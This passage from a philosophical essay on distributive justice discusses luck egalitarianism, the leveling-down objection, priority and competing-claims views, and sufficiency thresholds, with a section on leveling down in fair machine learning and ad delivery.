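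The averages hide large differences between countries. Norwegians chose the least inequality and the Chinese the most, according to Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?*. In *Attitudes to inequality*, Almås, Cappelen and colleagues (2022) sort people into three groups. Egalitarians equalize even when inequality comes from merit, libertarians accept inequality even when it comes from luck, and meritocrats accept inequality from merit but not from luck. Each spectator saw only one treatment, so the researchers estimate a country's share of meritocrats as the share who accept inequality from merit minus the share who accept inequality from luck.

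On this measure, meritocrats make up 37.5 percent of Americans and 42.5 percent of Norwegians. The main difference between the two countries is that the United States has more libertarians and Norway has more egalitarians. Meritocrats are most common in rich Western countries, and their share rises with national income, with a correlation of about 0.62. They are few in China and India, where the libertarian view is more common than anywhere else. So the luck egalitarian starting point, that luck makes an inequality unfair, is far from universal. The word "luck" may also mean different things in different places. Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, told Science Norway that some cultures have no concept of luck because they believe everything that happens has a meaning.

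The meritocrats are not necessarily luck egalitarians. A worker may be more productive because she tried harder or because she is more talented, and most luck egalitarians count talent as brute luck. The workers also did not choose to enter the lottery, so the experiment shows how people treat brute luck, not how they would treat an unlucky gambler or an uninsured driver.

An earlier experiment by Cappelen and colleagues came closer to Dworkin's distinction. Students chose how much to invest, the researchers assigned each of them a rate of return, and the students then divided the proceeds in pairs. Substantial numbers accepted inequalities from both investment choices and rates of return, from neither, or, like luck egalitarians, only from investment choices.

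Roemer's ranking is further from how people reward effort. Andre (2021) found that people do not correct for circumstances that shape others' choices, because they cannot be sure what others would have done in equal circumstances. They reward the person who worked more, even when the other person had less reason to work. A government that ranked effort within types would compensate people for disadvantages that many of its voters ignore.

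## Leveling down, and whether comparisons between people matter

Even egalitarians who disagree about luck and choice agree that some gaps between people are flaws in an outcome. Moving from option 2 to option 1 removes such a gap by lowering A from five bits to two while B and C stay at two. The change is worse for A and better for nobody. According to the leveling-down objection, anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must still say that the change makes the outcome better in at least one respect.

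Parfit, who gave the objection its name, illustrated it with a natural disaster that leaves better-off people with no more than anyone else. He also imagined destroying the eyes of sighted people, which would remove an inequality without helping any blind person. Someone who cared only about equality would welcome both events. A pluralist, who also cares about the total, would think them bad overall but would still have to admit that they were good in one respect.

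### Better in one way, worse overall

Parfit divided pluralists into Strong Egalitarians, who think leveling down sometimes makes an outcome better overall, and Moderate Egalitarians, who think the loss to the better-off always outweighs the gain in equality. Many egalitarians believe the Moderate view is a sufficient answer to the leveling-down objection. O'Neill calls the appeal to other values "a definitive response", and the economist Subramanian argues that leveling down is a problem only for people who value nothing but equality.

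In 2012 Parfit argued that this was no escape. A moral theory includes claims about which facts make outcomes better or worse, as well as about which outcomes are better overall, and we should reject a theory if its claims of the first kind are implausible. A theory on which a murder was slightly less bad if the victim had red hair would be a poor theory even if it always condemned murder. Critics of equality think the same about a theory on which blinding the sighted is in one way good.

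Parfit suspected that people who are troubled by this think they want wealth to be more equal, when they really want it to go to the people who have least. He thought the objection had considerable force, but that it was not absurd to reject it.

### When a mixed objective levels down

A formula draws the line between Moderate and Strong Egalitarians exactly. Suppose a planner scores each outcome by the total number of bits minus λ (lambda) times the total of pairwise differences. Option 1 has six bits and no gaps, so it scores 6. Option 2 has nine bits and gaps totaling six, so it scores 9 − 6λ. If λ is above 1/2, the planner prefers option 1 and would take three bits from A even though nobody would benefit.

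The limit depends on the size of the group. In a group of n people, one more bit for the person at the top adds one to the total but widens the gap with each of the other n − 1 people. The score therefore falls if λ exceeds 1/(n−1). With λ at 0.1, the planner never levels down in a group of ten but does in a group of twelve. In a town of 10,001 people, the planner levels down unless λ is 0.0001 or less.

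For three people, the formula gives the lowest level a weight of 1 + 2λ, the middle level 1 and the highest level 1 − 2λ. Leveling down begins when the last weight becomes negative. When λ is 1/4, the weights are in the ratio 3:2:1, which is the rule that violated separability in the earlier case of Able, Baker and Rick. That rule never levels down, so a rule can avoid the objection without giving up comparisons between people.

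But the limit on λ also limits how much the planner can favor the worst-off. In a group of n people, the lowest person's weight is 1 + λ(n−1), and the middle person's is 1. Whatever the group's size, a planner who never levels down can therefore give a bit for the lowest person at most twice the weight of a bit for the middle person.

This is a problem for some of the Moderates Parfit described. They prefer half the people at 100 and half at 200 to everyone at 100, but think half at 70 and half at 200 is worse than everyone at 100. He argued that their position is substantial, because a large gap that hurts nobody can exist only if somebody has gained a lot. With this formula, a planner can make both judgments only in a group of fewer than 14 people. In larger groups, any λ low enough to avoid leveling down makes the outcome with half at 70 rank above the equal one. Moderates who want to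 make both judgments about a whole society would need another way to penalize gaps.

Prioritarians face no such limit. Every extra bit raises a sum of increasing functions, however strongly the formula favors people at the bottom.

### Can an outcome be worse if it is worse for nobody?

Temkin traces the force of the objection to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation can be worse than another in some respect only if it is worse for someone in some respect. If the Slogan is true, the gap in option 2 cannot be a flaw, because it harms nobody. Temkin thinks the Slogan is false and gives two main counterexamples.

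The first is a case that Parfit devised. One generation can use up natural resources and have children now, or it can save resources and have children a few years later. The later children would come from different eggs and sperm, so they would be different people. If the generation uses up the resources, the parents live better, and their children live less well than the other children would have. But that choice does not make these children worse off, since they would not otherwise have existed. Most people still think using up the resources is the worse choice, although it is worse for nobody.

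In the second case, sinners in the afterlife come to fare better than saints, whose lives stay the same. Temkin thinks this is worse with regard to justice, although nobody's life has become worse. Broome replied that it is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for them. Temkin then imagined an afterlife containing only sinners, all of whom fare better than saints would deserve to. If that is unjust, the injustice is hardly bad for the sinners. Broome saw no injustice there, since he thinks justice of this kind only concerns how people fare relative to others. Temkin thinks it also matters whether people get what they deserve in absolute terms.

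Some egalitarians similarly claim that inequality itself is always bad for the people who have less. Parfit replied that this would then be true in the Divided World too, where Europeans would be worse off because people across the Atlantic, whom they had never heard of, were doing better. He thought this conception of well-being was mistaken.

Temkin's attack on the Slogan is persuasive, but Parfit did not need the Slogan. He thought it less plausible than the leveling-down objection and said it could not strengthen the objection. Someone can believe that an outcome is better if wrongdoers are punished as they deserve, or if people keep their promises, even when nobody benefits, and still see nothing good in everyone becoming blind.

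Temkin thinks leveling down is good in one respect, because it leaves nobody unfairly worse off than anybody else. He accepts that a world in which everyone is blind is in one respect better than a world in which only some are, and adds, "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." He complains that his critics offer only an insistent denial. But his claim that unfairness is bad even when it hurts nobody also rests on a judgment about cases, and he gives readers who do not share that judgment little reason to change their minds.

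### Does the objection also apply to the priority view?

Ingmar Persson has argued that prioritarians cannot use this objection, because it applies to them too. In one version, which Temkin reports, people drawn to the Slogan should also accept that a change improves an outcome only to the extent that it benefits people. Prioritarians reject this, because they think that giving B a small benefit improves option 2 more than giving A an equal one. So they too believe that the value of an outcome depends on something besides how much people gain. This is a good reply only to prioritarians who rely on the Slogan, and Parfit does not.

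*Prioritarianism* (Weber 2014) discusses another version, about the average moral value of a benefit. If ξ is 1 and a person with zero bits contributes nothing, the nine bits in option 2 have a total value of 2.47, or 0.27 per bit, and the six bits in option 1 have a total value of 2.25, or 0.375 per bit. Leveling down raises the average because it removes the three bits that counted least. Weber replies that prioritarians care about the total of weighted benefits, which falls, and not about the average. Leveling down might also raise people's average height, and that would be no objection to their view either.

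Campbell Brown's argument is harder to dismiss. He holds that one outcome is better than another in a certain respect if it would be better overall were that the only relevant difference between them. A prioritarian always prefers the more equal of two outcomes with the same total, so by Brown's test a prioritarian must say that option 1 is better than option 2 in respect of equality. The decomposition theorem supports him to some extent, because any prioritarian score can be written as the total minus a measure of inequality, and that measure falls when A loses three bits. Weber answers that equality has no value of its own for a prioritarian. If so, the inequality term is only a by-product of the algebra. The reply is sound, but it means the objection concerns people's reasons for a ranking and not the ranking itself.

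Weber also warns that a careless version of the priority view does level down. Suppose a planner multiplies each person's whole gain or loss by the weight at the level where that person starts, 2^(−x). Moving from option 2 to (2,1,5) takes three bits from A at a weight of 1/32 and one bit from B at 1/4, and gives C three bits at 1/4, for a net gain of 0.41. Moving from there to (2,2,2) gives B one bit at 1/2 and takes three bits from C at 1/32, for another net gain of 0.41. Together, the two moves turn option 2 into option 1, which leaves A three bits worse off and nobody better off. The correct formula gives each successive bit a smaller weight, which makes the first move a net loss.

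### Equality for the sake of how people live together

On O'Neill's relational view, leveling down can make things better for someone in some respect. In an affluent society divided by class, half the people are at 100 and half at 150. In a society without classes, everyone would be at 99. Everyone would be worse off overall, but many people would have more self-respect and nobody would have to defer to a master. O'Neill calls this the weaker version of the case.

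O'Neill then supposes, though he thinks it hardly possible, that nobody gains in any respect. An egalitarian can still say that a society of equals has a value beyond what it does for each member. He accepts the objection only in the "starkest" version, where the class society gives way to one in which everyone is at 75 and two groups take turns oppressing each other. The levels are equal, but people relate to one another no better than before. He thinks there is nothing good about this kind of equality, and that telic egalitarians are wrong to think otherwise.

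Whether moving from option 2 to option 1 counts as leveling down can therefore depend on what A can do with the extra bits. If A can use them to veto what B does, B cannot reliably reach four outcomes, and a correct measurement would put B below two bits in option 2. Taking away A's power would then raise B's level, so the move would not be leveling down. The measure could still miss harm to B's status, as when B can do everything B could do before but A's friends treat B as an inferior.

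O'Neill also concludes that the leveling-down objection has no independent force. He argues that if there were good grounds for thinking inequality bad in itself, a pluralist could accept the consequences, and if there are none, we should reject the claim anyway. But checking a principle against a clear case is an ordinary way to find out whether there are good grounds for it, and O'Neill uses the same method to reach his own verdict on the starkest version.

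### Inequality that counts only when equality would help

Other egalitarians attach a condition to their principle so that it never favors leveling down. Parfit suggested two versions. On the first, we have a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the worse-off. On the second, people who are worse off through no fault or choice of their own have a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim that others be brought down. O'Neill considers such views peculiar, and egalitarian only in a weak sense. He thinks that when an inequality results from wrongdoing, justice can give us a reason to remove it even by leveling down.

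Lange (2016), in *Restricted Prioritarianism or Competing Claims?*, draws on Jonathan Dancy's work to make the condition seem less arbitrary. A promise gives someone a reason to act only if it was not forced. The absence of force enables the promise to be a reason, but is not itself a reason to do what was promised. Similarly, an inequality might give us a reason to act only if somebody has a claim that acting would meet.

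Lange doubts that this works. Suppose a choice will determine who is born. Either Anne and Betty will exist, both with moderate impairments, or Charlie will exist with a very slight impairment and Daisy with a very severe one. Total well-being is the same either way. Nobody has a claim to be brought into existence, but there seems to be a moral reason to choose the equal outcome. However, a prioritarian would make the same choice because Daisy would be so badly off, so the example does not show that the reason is equality itself.

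Building the condition into the mixed objective creates a further difficulty. Suppose that, when comparing two outcomes, the planner counts a gap only if the person on its lower side would be better off in the other outcome. Let λ be 2, and add a fifth option, (1,3,3).

| Comparison | Scores | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Option 2 (5,2,2) with option 1 (2,2,2) | 9 and 6; gaps in option 2 don't count | Option 2 |
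| Option 1 (2,2,2) with (1,3,3) | 6 and −1 | Option 1 |
| (1,3,3) with option 2 (5,2,2) | −1 and −3 | (1,3,3) |

The planner prefers option 2 to option 1, option 1 to the new option, and the new option to option 2. These preferences are circular, so whichever option the planner picks, there is another the planner prefers. An egalitarian who is describing reasons for action may be able to accept this, since our reasons can depend on the available alternatives. But a distributive rule has to rank outcomes, and this one can't put these three in order.

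### One person at risk, and a group

Leveling down suggests that only absolute levels matter, but a test that Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve devised in 2009 suggests the opposite. As Weber describes it, a healthy young woman will soon develop one of two conditions, with equal probability. One would confine her to bed, and the other would make it hard for her to walk more than two kilometers. She can take only one treatment, and must take it before anybody knows which condition she has. The first treatment would turn the very severe impairment into a severe one, so that she could leave her bed but would need help to sit up and move about. The second would cure the slight impairment completely. She is indifferent between the treatments, so they are equally good for her on a scale built from choices under risk. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that a well-meaning stranger choosing for her should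 also be indifferent.

Now suppose that half the members of a group are certain to develop the very severe condition and the other half the slight one. The group could be as small as two people. The possible benefits are the same size as before, and the stranger can again provide only one treatment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve say that this time the stranger should help the people who would otherwise be confined to bed.

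Most readers agree about the group. Prioritarians have difficulty treating the two cases differently, because the extra weight they give a benefit depends only on how badly off the recipient would be, which is the same in both. They should therefore favor the treatment for the very severe impairment even when only one person is involved. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that this ignores the difference between one life and several. A person may accept the risk of a loss for a gain she might get herself, but somebody who is certain to be confined to bed gets nothing when a stranger cures another person's slight limp. The two cases differ because the people in the group have conflicting interests and some are worse off than others, which seems to show that comparisons between people matter.

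Several philosophers have defended the priority view. O'Neill argues that the young woman's indifference shows only that the treatments are equally valuable for her, and that they might still differ in moral value. Thomas Porter points out that respect for the separateness of persons cannot forbid all trade-offs between people, since almost nothing would then be permissible, so critics would have to show that it forbids the prioritarian ones. Andrew Williams proposes applying extra weight only where people's interests conflict. Weber thinks this defense may lose the priority view's advantage over egalitarianism, because it concerns what we owe people rather than which outcomes are better, and a deontic egalitarian can also explain the difference between the cases and, if Parfit is right, avoid the leveling-down objection.

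### Parfit's reply

In his 2012 defense, Parfit takes a case like the young woman's and adds a second person. Tom is equally likely to be at level 10 or level 80. A doctor can give him a treatment that would raise him to 20 if he is at 10, or another that would raise him to 91 if he is at 80. Otsuka and Voorhoeve would allow the doctor to choose the second, larger benefit if Tom is considered alone. Now suppose there is also Ted, who will be badly off if Tom is well off, and vice versa. Otsuka thinks the doctor should then give the smaller benefit to whichever of them is badly off. Parfit objects that Tom faces the same risks and possible benefits as before, and that Ted's are just like his. If Tom could justly complain in the second case that the doctor should have helped him when he was at 10, it is hard to see why he could not make the same complaint in the first.

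Otsuka and Voorhoeve would answer that only the second case contains two people with competing claims. Parfit noted that in the real world Tom is never alone. If most people are at level 50 and Tom is at level 10, he is worse off than they are, so an egalitarian would also have a reason to help him. To separate the two views, we have to imagine a universe in which nobody can be better or worse off than anyone else.

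Parfit offered a test of this kind. In one hell, fifteen people each suffer agony for a hundred years. In another, a billion people each suffer agony for one minute. The second contains more suffering in total, about 1,900 years against 1,500, and neither contains any inequality. Parfit thought the first clearly worse, and only prioritarians can explain this by how badly off each person is. But the example supports priority only for someone who thinks a billion separate minutes of agony can be added together like this. A critic could say that no number of one-minute agonies amounts to a hundred years of agony, and so explain the judgment without giving extra weight to anyone.

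Parfit then considered a second pair of cases, in which prioritarians seem unable to explain why it matters whether a gain and a loss go to the same person. In the first case, Jack is 40 and needs treatment. He can have a cure that lets him live to 70, or one with equal chances of letting him live to 90 or to 60. A prioritarian might slightly prefer the gamble. In the second case, the safe treatment lets Jack and Jill both live to 70. The gamble gives equal chances that Jack lives to 60 and Jill to 70, or that Jack lives to 70 and Jill to 90. The possible gain and loss are the same size as before, but now Jill would get the gain and Jack would bear the loss. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think this difference can make the gamble wrong.

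Parfit agreed, and explained it by considering people's prospects as well as outcomes. When Jack gambles alone, his life expectancy rises from 70 to 75. When he and Jill share the gamble, his falls to 65 while hers rises to 80. A prioritarian who gives extra weight to people with poor prospects will therefore find the shared gamble less attractive, for reasons that don't depend on the gap between Jack and Jill.

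This answers the objection about Jack and Jill, but prioritarians now have to decide how much weight to give prospects relative to outcomes. They also still disagree with Otsuka and Voorhoeve about the young woman. Parfit said that we should usually treat people as they would prefer, and that we may be cautious on their behalf when we don't know what they want. But the young woman is indifferent between the treatments, so the stranger can't choose by her preference, and Parfit's view still favors treating the very severe impairment. Anyone who is sure that the stranger may choose either treatment has a reason to think Parfit is wrong.

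### The competing claims view

Voorhoeve, Otsuka and Marc Fleurbaey propose what they call the competing claims view. As Lange sets it out, a person has a claim to a benefit only if her own well-being is at stake. Her claim is stronger the more she stands to gain, and the worse off she is relative to the people whose interests conflict with hers. On this view, a decision has to be justifiable to each person affected.

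On this view, comparisons between people matter, but leveling down is not good in any respect. Between options 1 and 2, A has a claim to three bits. B and C have the same two bits either way, so neither has a claim, and A should get the three bits. If instead a council could give one bit to either A or B in option 2, both would have claims, and B's would be stronger because B is three bits behind A.

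Lange thinks the competing claims view does not go far enough, and imagines a parent who will have one of two pairs of twins, with equal chances. On a scale where 1 is full health, the pair will be Anne at 0.5 and Betty at 0.2, or Chloe at 0.5 and Daisy at 1. Moving to the coast would raise Anne to 0.7 if she is born, and moving to the mountains would do the same for Chloe. Neither move would help Betty or Daisy. Lange thinks the parent should choose the mountains, because Chloe would be worse off than her twin while Anne would be better off than hers. On the priority view, the moves are equally good, since Anne and Chloe start at the same level. The same is true on the original competing claims view, because Betty and Daisy have nothing at stake. Lange therefore proposes that the strength of a person's claim should depend on everyone who exists alongside her.

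It is not obvious that the parent should prefer the mountains, since one might think that the family caring for Betty would need help more. The modified view also gives up separability, because Daisy's good health strengthens Chloe's claim even though neither move affects Daisy. Parfit rejected this. He thought that claims depend only on how badly off the claimants are, and that egalitarians who disagree have to say which other people count, whether neighbors, compatriots or everyone who ever lives.

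The competing claims view has a limited scope as well. It applies only where somebody can benefit from a decision, so it can't be used to judge whether a natural disaster that made everyone equally badly off would be good in any way. It also gives no guidance when a choice determines who will exist. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that it could be only one part of a complete theory. Even so, it weakens the usual argument from the leveling-down objection to the priority view, because someone who believes that leveling down achieves nothing can still think that how much one person has affects what we owe another.

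### Leveling down in machine learning

Leveling down also happens in software. Programs that sort people into categories, such as high or low risk of cancer, often work better for some demographic groups than for others, and their designers may require them to perform equally well for all groups. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023), an early study of the problem, found that programs often meet such requirements partly by performing worse for the group they had served better.

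This happens because the designer instructs the program both to be as accurate as possible and to make some measure equal across groups, such as recall, the share of people with a condition whom the program correctly identifies. The second instruction does not specify how high the equal level should be. The program loses the least accuracy by changing its least certain predictions in both groups. Raising the worse-off group all the way to the other's level would mean changing predictions made with high confidence, which would reduce accuracy more.

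Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary lung cancer program that misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The hospital can first relabel Black patients whose risk is uncertain as high-risk, which catches more cancers but also causes some false alarms. When further relabeling would reduce accuracy too much, the hospital can still close the remaining gap by relabeling some white patients as low-risk. More white patients would then have undetected cancer, and no Black patient would be better off.

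They also ran tutorial code from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. In Fairlearn they enforced three kinds of equality on a standard dataset about adults, and in IBM's toolkit they reweighted the training data from a dataset about German credit applicants. In each case the gap narrowed because the disadvantaged group did better and the advantaged group did worse. This is milder than the leveling down Parfit had in mind, since one group gained. They object to the part of the advantaged group's loss that does not contribute to the other group's gain. They cite a harsher result from computer vision, where Zietlow and colleagues found that most fairness methods lowered average recall for every group.

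Researchers can easily miss such losses because they usually report only the difference between groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues consider whether leveling down could be justified by its effects on social relations, as O'Neill's view allows, and conclude that the field does not collect the evidence needed to tell. They recommend that designers set a minimum rate for every group instead of equal rates, which resembles a sufficiency rule applied to groups.

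Later work has shown that changing the underlying theory of justice is not enough to prevent leveling down. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) considers fairness criteria modeled on sufficiency and maximin. If designers require an equal share of each group to be above a threshold, a program with 90 percent of one group and 70 percent of another above it could comply by bringing both down to 60 percent. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes losses caused by the fairness method from losses that limited resources make unavoidable. A clinic with a fixed number of scans can give more to one group only by giving fewer to another. Philosophers would not call this leveling down, because one group gets the scans the other loses.

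*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) models an online platform that has to show ads equally to men and women while advertisers compete for their attention. When competition had large side effects, the platform's best way to comply was to make men worse off without benefiting women. Requiring the platform to show as many ads as before prevented this.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system Meta uses to comply with a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The settlement requires Meta to bring the race and gender mix of the people who see a housing ad closer to that of the eligible audience. It counts how often an ad appears, not how many people it reaches, so Meta can comply by showing the ad repeatedly to the same people or by reducing everyone's access. In pairs of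 identical campaigns run with and without the system, it reduced the disparities, but the ads reached fewer people for the same money. An alternative that split each ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system and cost advertisers less.

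## Where the threshold lies and what happens around it

A hospital that followed Mittelstadt and colleagues' advice and set a minimum cancer detection rate for every group of patients would still have to choose that rate. Anyone who thinks people should have enough capability must likewise decide how much is enough, and how to treat people above and below that threshold.

### Choosing the level

If a council sets the threshold at three bits, someone will ask why not 2.9 or 3.1. Arneson put this question to Arthur Ripstein, who thought justice should give everyone the resources for "meaningful agency". As Timmer (2021) recounts in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, Arneson replied that agency comes in degrees and that no particular degree creates claims of justice. He also held that a small change in the facts that matter should not produce a large change in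 what we ought to do. With a threshold of three bits, someone at 2.99 may have an urgent claim and someone at 3.01 none.

Timmer has several answers. One is that day differs from night even though no particular minute divides them, so a blurred boundary does not show that there is no difference between having enough and having too little. That is true, but daylight fades gradually, and Arneson objects to a sudden drop. Another is that critics often accept sudden drops themselves. Rawls gave basic liberties absolute priority over equal opportunity, so a person whose liberties become secure also goes from having first claim to having none. This works against followers of Rawls, but Timmer accepts that prioritarians escape the objection because their weights decline smoothly.

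Timmer's main reply is that a threshold can be part of the best account of what people owe each other even if it isn't a fact about human nature that researchers could discover, and even if the exact number is somewhat arbitrary. A fair democratic procedure could settle the number if people can challenge it later, and officials could treat unclear cases as falling below the line. Tax brackets and voting ages work in much the same way. But a voting age doesn't imply that a teenager's judgment suddenly improves on one birthday, and a sufficientarian who defends the threshold this way gives up the claim that something important happens exactly there.

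The general height of the threshold causes a separate problem, which *Capabilitarian Sufficiency* takes from Paula Casal. If the threshold covers only basic needs, reaching it is clearly urgent, but it is hard to believe that nothing above it matters. If it is as high as contentment, indifference above it is easier to accept, but lifting a mildly discontented person over it no longer seems urgent. With a threshold of one bit, everybody in the example has enough in all four options. With a threshold of ten bits, nobody does, so the ranking depends entirely on the rule for people below the threshold. Squared shortfall would then rank the options 2, 4, 3, 1, the same order as the Kolm–Pollak formula with ξ at 0.3. A threshold this high turns sufficiency into a mild priority view for everyone in the example. If the threshold instead rises with what other people have, as it does for political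 influence, sufficiency moves closer to equality.

Crisp places the threshold where a life is good enough that compassion no longer applies, and guesses that eighty years of high-quality life is enough for any being. He admits that a spectator who knew of trillions of far better-off beings elsewhere in the universe might set it higher. His threshold also applies to animals. Suppose the threshold is a welfare level of 5, a contented dog is at 3, and a thousand people in considerable pain are at 6. Crisp's principle favors giving the dog better biscuits over raising all the people to 20. He is prepared to entertain this conclusion, but if the threshold were 7, the people would have priority too. A small disagreement about the level therefore decides whether relieving their pain takes precedence over improving the dog's biscuits.

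### Just below the line and far below it

Frankfurt suggested getting as many people as possible to the threshold when there is too little for everyone to reach it. Shlomi Segall objected with a case in which Smith is badly off and Jones is worse off. The same help would bring Smith above the threshold but leave Jones just short of it, so Frankfurt's rule requires helping Smith, however much more Jones would gain. The rule can even justify taking from the worst-off, as it does when the threshold is three bits and it ranks option 3 above option 2.

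Dale Dorsey accepts such results. He holds that an outcome with more people at the basic minimum is better, however people fare above and below it. His view is most plausible for goods that come in steps, such as the five units that each person needs to survive in Frankfurt's example. But capability usually comes by degrees. Someone who goes from one bit to two gains something, even if the threshold is three.

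Most sufficientarians therefore give more weight to people further below the line. Crisp does this, but he noticed that relieving the migraines of several thousand people just below the threshold could still outweigh freeing one person at level 1 from a torture chamber. He replies that his principle lets him give great weight to the size of each person's benefit. A prioritarian could make the same adjustment, so the threshold does not help solve this case.

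### People who cannot reach the line

Some people will stay below any reasonable threshold whatever others do for them. Widerquist (2010) argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that, because there will always be rare diseases and accidents that are hard to prevent, a society that gives people below the line absolute priority over any benefit above it must spend all its discretionary money on harder and harder cases. Nobody would ever rise above the threshold, so the minimum would become a maximum.

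Suppose C has one bit and a rare disease, the threshold is three bits, and the council has ten million dollars. The first million spent on treatment adds half a bit to C's level, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on, so C never reaches two bits. Each million spent on A, who is already above the threshold, adds half a bit. Under absolute priority, the council spends all ten million on C, although the last million adds less than a thousandth of a bit. If the council instead maximizes the number of people who reach the threshold, it spends nothing on C, because no sum would bring C to three bits.

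Nussbaum refuses to abandon people in C's position. She sets the same thresholds for people with severe cognitive disabilities as for everyone else, and lets guardians exercise some capabilities for them where necessary. This answers the charge of neglect but does not limit the cost. Crisp limits the cost by ignoring trivial benefits, which requires a second line, separating trivial from nontrivial gains.

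A weighted priority avoids both extremes. If a bit below the threshold counts ten times as much as a bit above it, the council spends four million on C and the remaining six on A. A fifth million would add a thirty-second of a bit for C, which even multiplied by ten is less than the half bit it would add for A. Widerquist's argument therefore defeats absolute priority, but not the belief that people below the line have a stronger claim.

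### Inequality among people who have enough

Casal imagines a hospital that already gives every patient enough medicine, food and comfort, and then receives a large donation. The administrators arbitrarily spend all of it on a few patients, who get rooms for their visitors, delicious meals and the best in world cinema. Casal thinks this is unfair, but a sufficientarian who accepts the negative thesis cannot say so. If the threshold is one bit, that sufficientarian must also be indifferent between dividing eleven bits as (9,1,1) and as (4,4,3).

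The hospital case is weaker than it looks, because the unfairness may come from the administrators' conduct. Under Scanlon's principle that an institution must meet equal claims equally, they would have acted wrongly even if inequality above the threshold did not matter in general. Casal's tsunami case does not depend on favoritism. After the disaster, it seems that the wealthiest people should give the most, but if everybody who could pay would still have enough afterward, a sufficientarian has no reason to ask more of a billionaire than of someone who barely has enough. Likewise, if a progressive tax and a regressive one would both secure enough for everyone, a sufficientarian cannot prefer the progressive tax on distributive grounds.

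Arneson made the broader complaint in his essay on basic capability equality, "Good Enough Is Not Good Enough." A person slightly above the line may still gain a great deal from help, but under the negative thesis that gain counts no more than an equal gain to a billionaire.

Some sufficientarians deny that the inequalities in such examples could be as large as the numbers suggest. Lasse Nielsen calls this the illusion of numbers. Shields (2017), in *Reply to Critics*, answers that doubting whether such inequalities are possible does not defend the negative thesis, which implies that huge inequalities above the threshold would not matter even if they were possible. He also finds it odd to trust the numbers below the threshold but not above it.

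*How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields 2025) offers a more promising defense. It distinguishes the demands of justice, which concern how to weigh competing claims, from its bounds, which determine what counts as a claim of justice. For example, nobody has a claim of justice to a best friend supplied by the state, however much the friend would help. If claims to more than enough are also out of bounds, the patients in Casal's hospital have no claims of justice to the luxuries, so there are no such claims to weigh.

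This defense needs a reason for drawing the boundary at the threshold. Axelsen and Shields first consider goods that stop being useful beyond a certain amount. If 100 units of vitamin K meet all of a person's needs, there is no reason of justice to be concerned that one person has 100 and another has 200, but there is a reason to be concerned about someone with 99. They conclude that this cannot support a general threshold, because more resources can nearly always improve people's health and security. Capability in bits has no natural ceiling either, since in principle the number of reachable outcomes can always double again. Even for goods like vitamin K, a prioritarian can agree that nobody benefits from more than 100 units, so this kind of threshold does not distinguish sufficientarianism from prioritarianism.

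### When capabilities conflict

All these examples measure capability on a single scale. If each capability has its own threshold, a person can be far above one and below another, and on Nussbaum's view the surplus does not make up for the shortfall.

Nussbaum's thresholds don't fully determine whom a government should help first when it cannot remove every shortfall. Timmer compares Rich, who has enough of two capabilities, with Poor, who is short of one, and Superpoor, who is short of the other. Poor and Superpoor both have priority over Rich, but the thresholds don't rank one above the other. A government that refuses trade-offs but can fund only a clinic or a school will still make one.

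Nussbaum calls a choice tragic when every option pushes somebody below a threshold, so that each involves a wrong even if one is clearly better. In *Creating Capabilities* she describes poor parents in India who need their children's wages to survive. Sending the children to school threatens the family's health, and keeping them at work denies them an education. An ordinary comparison of costs and benefits only identifies the better option. Nussbaum thinks a government should also ask how to arrange things so that nobody faces this choice again. The Indian state of Kerala, for example, introduced flexible school hours and school meals, which let poor children study without leaving their families much worse off.

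Seeing the choice as tragic is a good reason to reform schools, but it does not help an official decide what to do this year. Timmer notes that Nussbaum has suggested that cost–benefit analysis may be necessary when capabilities conflict, although it cannot fully express what people lose. Nussbaum also borrows from Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit the idea that some capabilities are fertile, meaning they tend to promote others. If literacy helps people find work, protect their health and take part in politics, it makes sense to fund literacy first. This is a practical way to set priorities without a common scale, except where two capabilities are equally fertile.

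### Softer thresholds, and how far they differ from priority

In *The Prospects for Sufficientarianism*, Shields (2012) argues for replacing the negative thesis with the shift thesis, which holds that once a person has enough, the reasons for giving that person more change but do not disappear. He describes two ways they can change.

Some reasons to benefit people can be fully satisfied while others remain. For example, a reason to give people the conditions for forming their own beliefs freely may be satisfied once they have those conditions. A shift can also happen where the weight of one reason falls to that of another. Suppose one reason gives a person's first bit of capability a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, while a reason to expand anybody's options gives every bit a weight of 1/8. If the weightier reason decides, priority to the worse-off governs the first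 three bits, and every later bit counts for 1/8.

On these numbers, options 2 and 4 tie for first at 2.63, and options 1 and 3 score 2.25. A tenth bit for A in option 4 would put that option first. The shift therefore lets large gains to one well-off person outweigh losses to people far below the line, which would not happen here under the Kolm–Pollak formula with ξ at 1. Shields would not object to this in principle, since he rejects absolute priority. A planner who wanted to protect B and C would need a smaller constant weight or a limit on how much gains above the line can add.

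Shields leaves open which principle applies above the threshold. Vandamme (2017) writes in *Why not More Equality?* that this makes Shields agnostic about inequality there, whereas defenders of the negative thesis are indifferent to it. Shields accepts the description and replies that a principle of sufficiency can be at most one part of a theory of justice.

Robert Huseby uses two thresholds, which addresses Casal's dilemma more directly. As Basili and colleagues describe his 2010 view, both theses apply to the upper threshold, which marks contentment, while the lower one marks subsistence and signals who may need help most urgently. In his 2020 version, the positive thesis applies to the lower threshold and the negative thesis to the upper one, so basic needs are urgent and indifference begins only when people are doing well. But he then has to justify two levels and say what matters between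 them. Yitzhak Benbaji uses several thresholds, with stronger priority for people below the lower ones. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* argues that sufficientarians should also accept a different kind of upper limit, above which people have too much.

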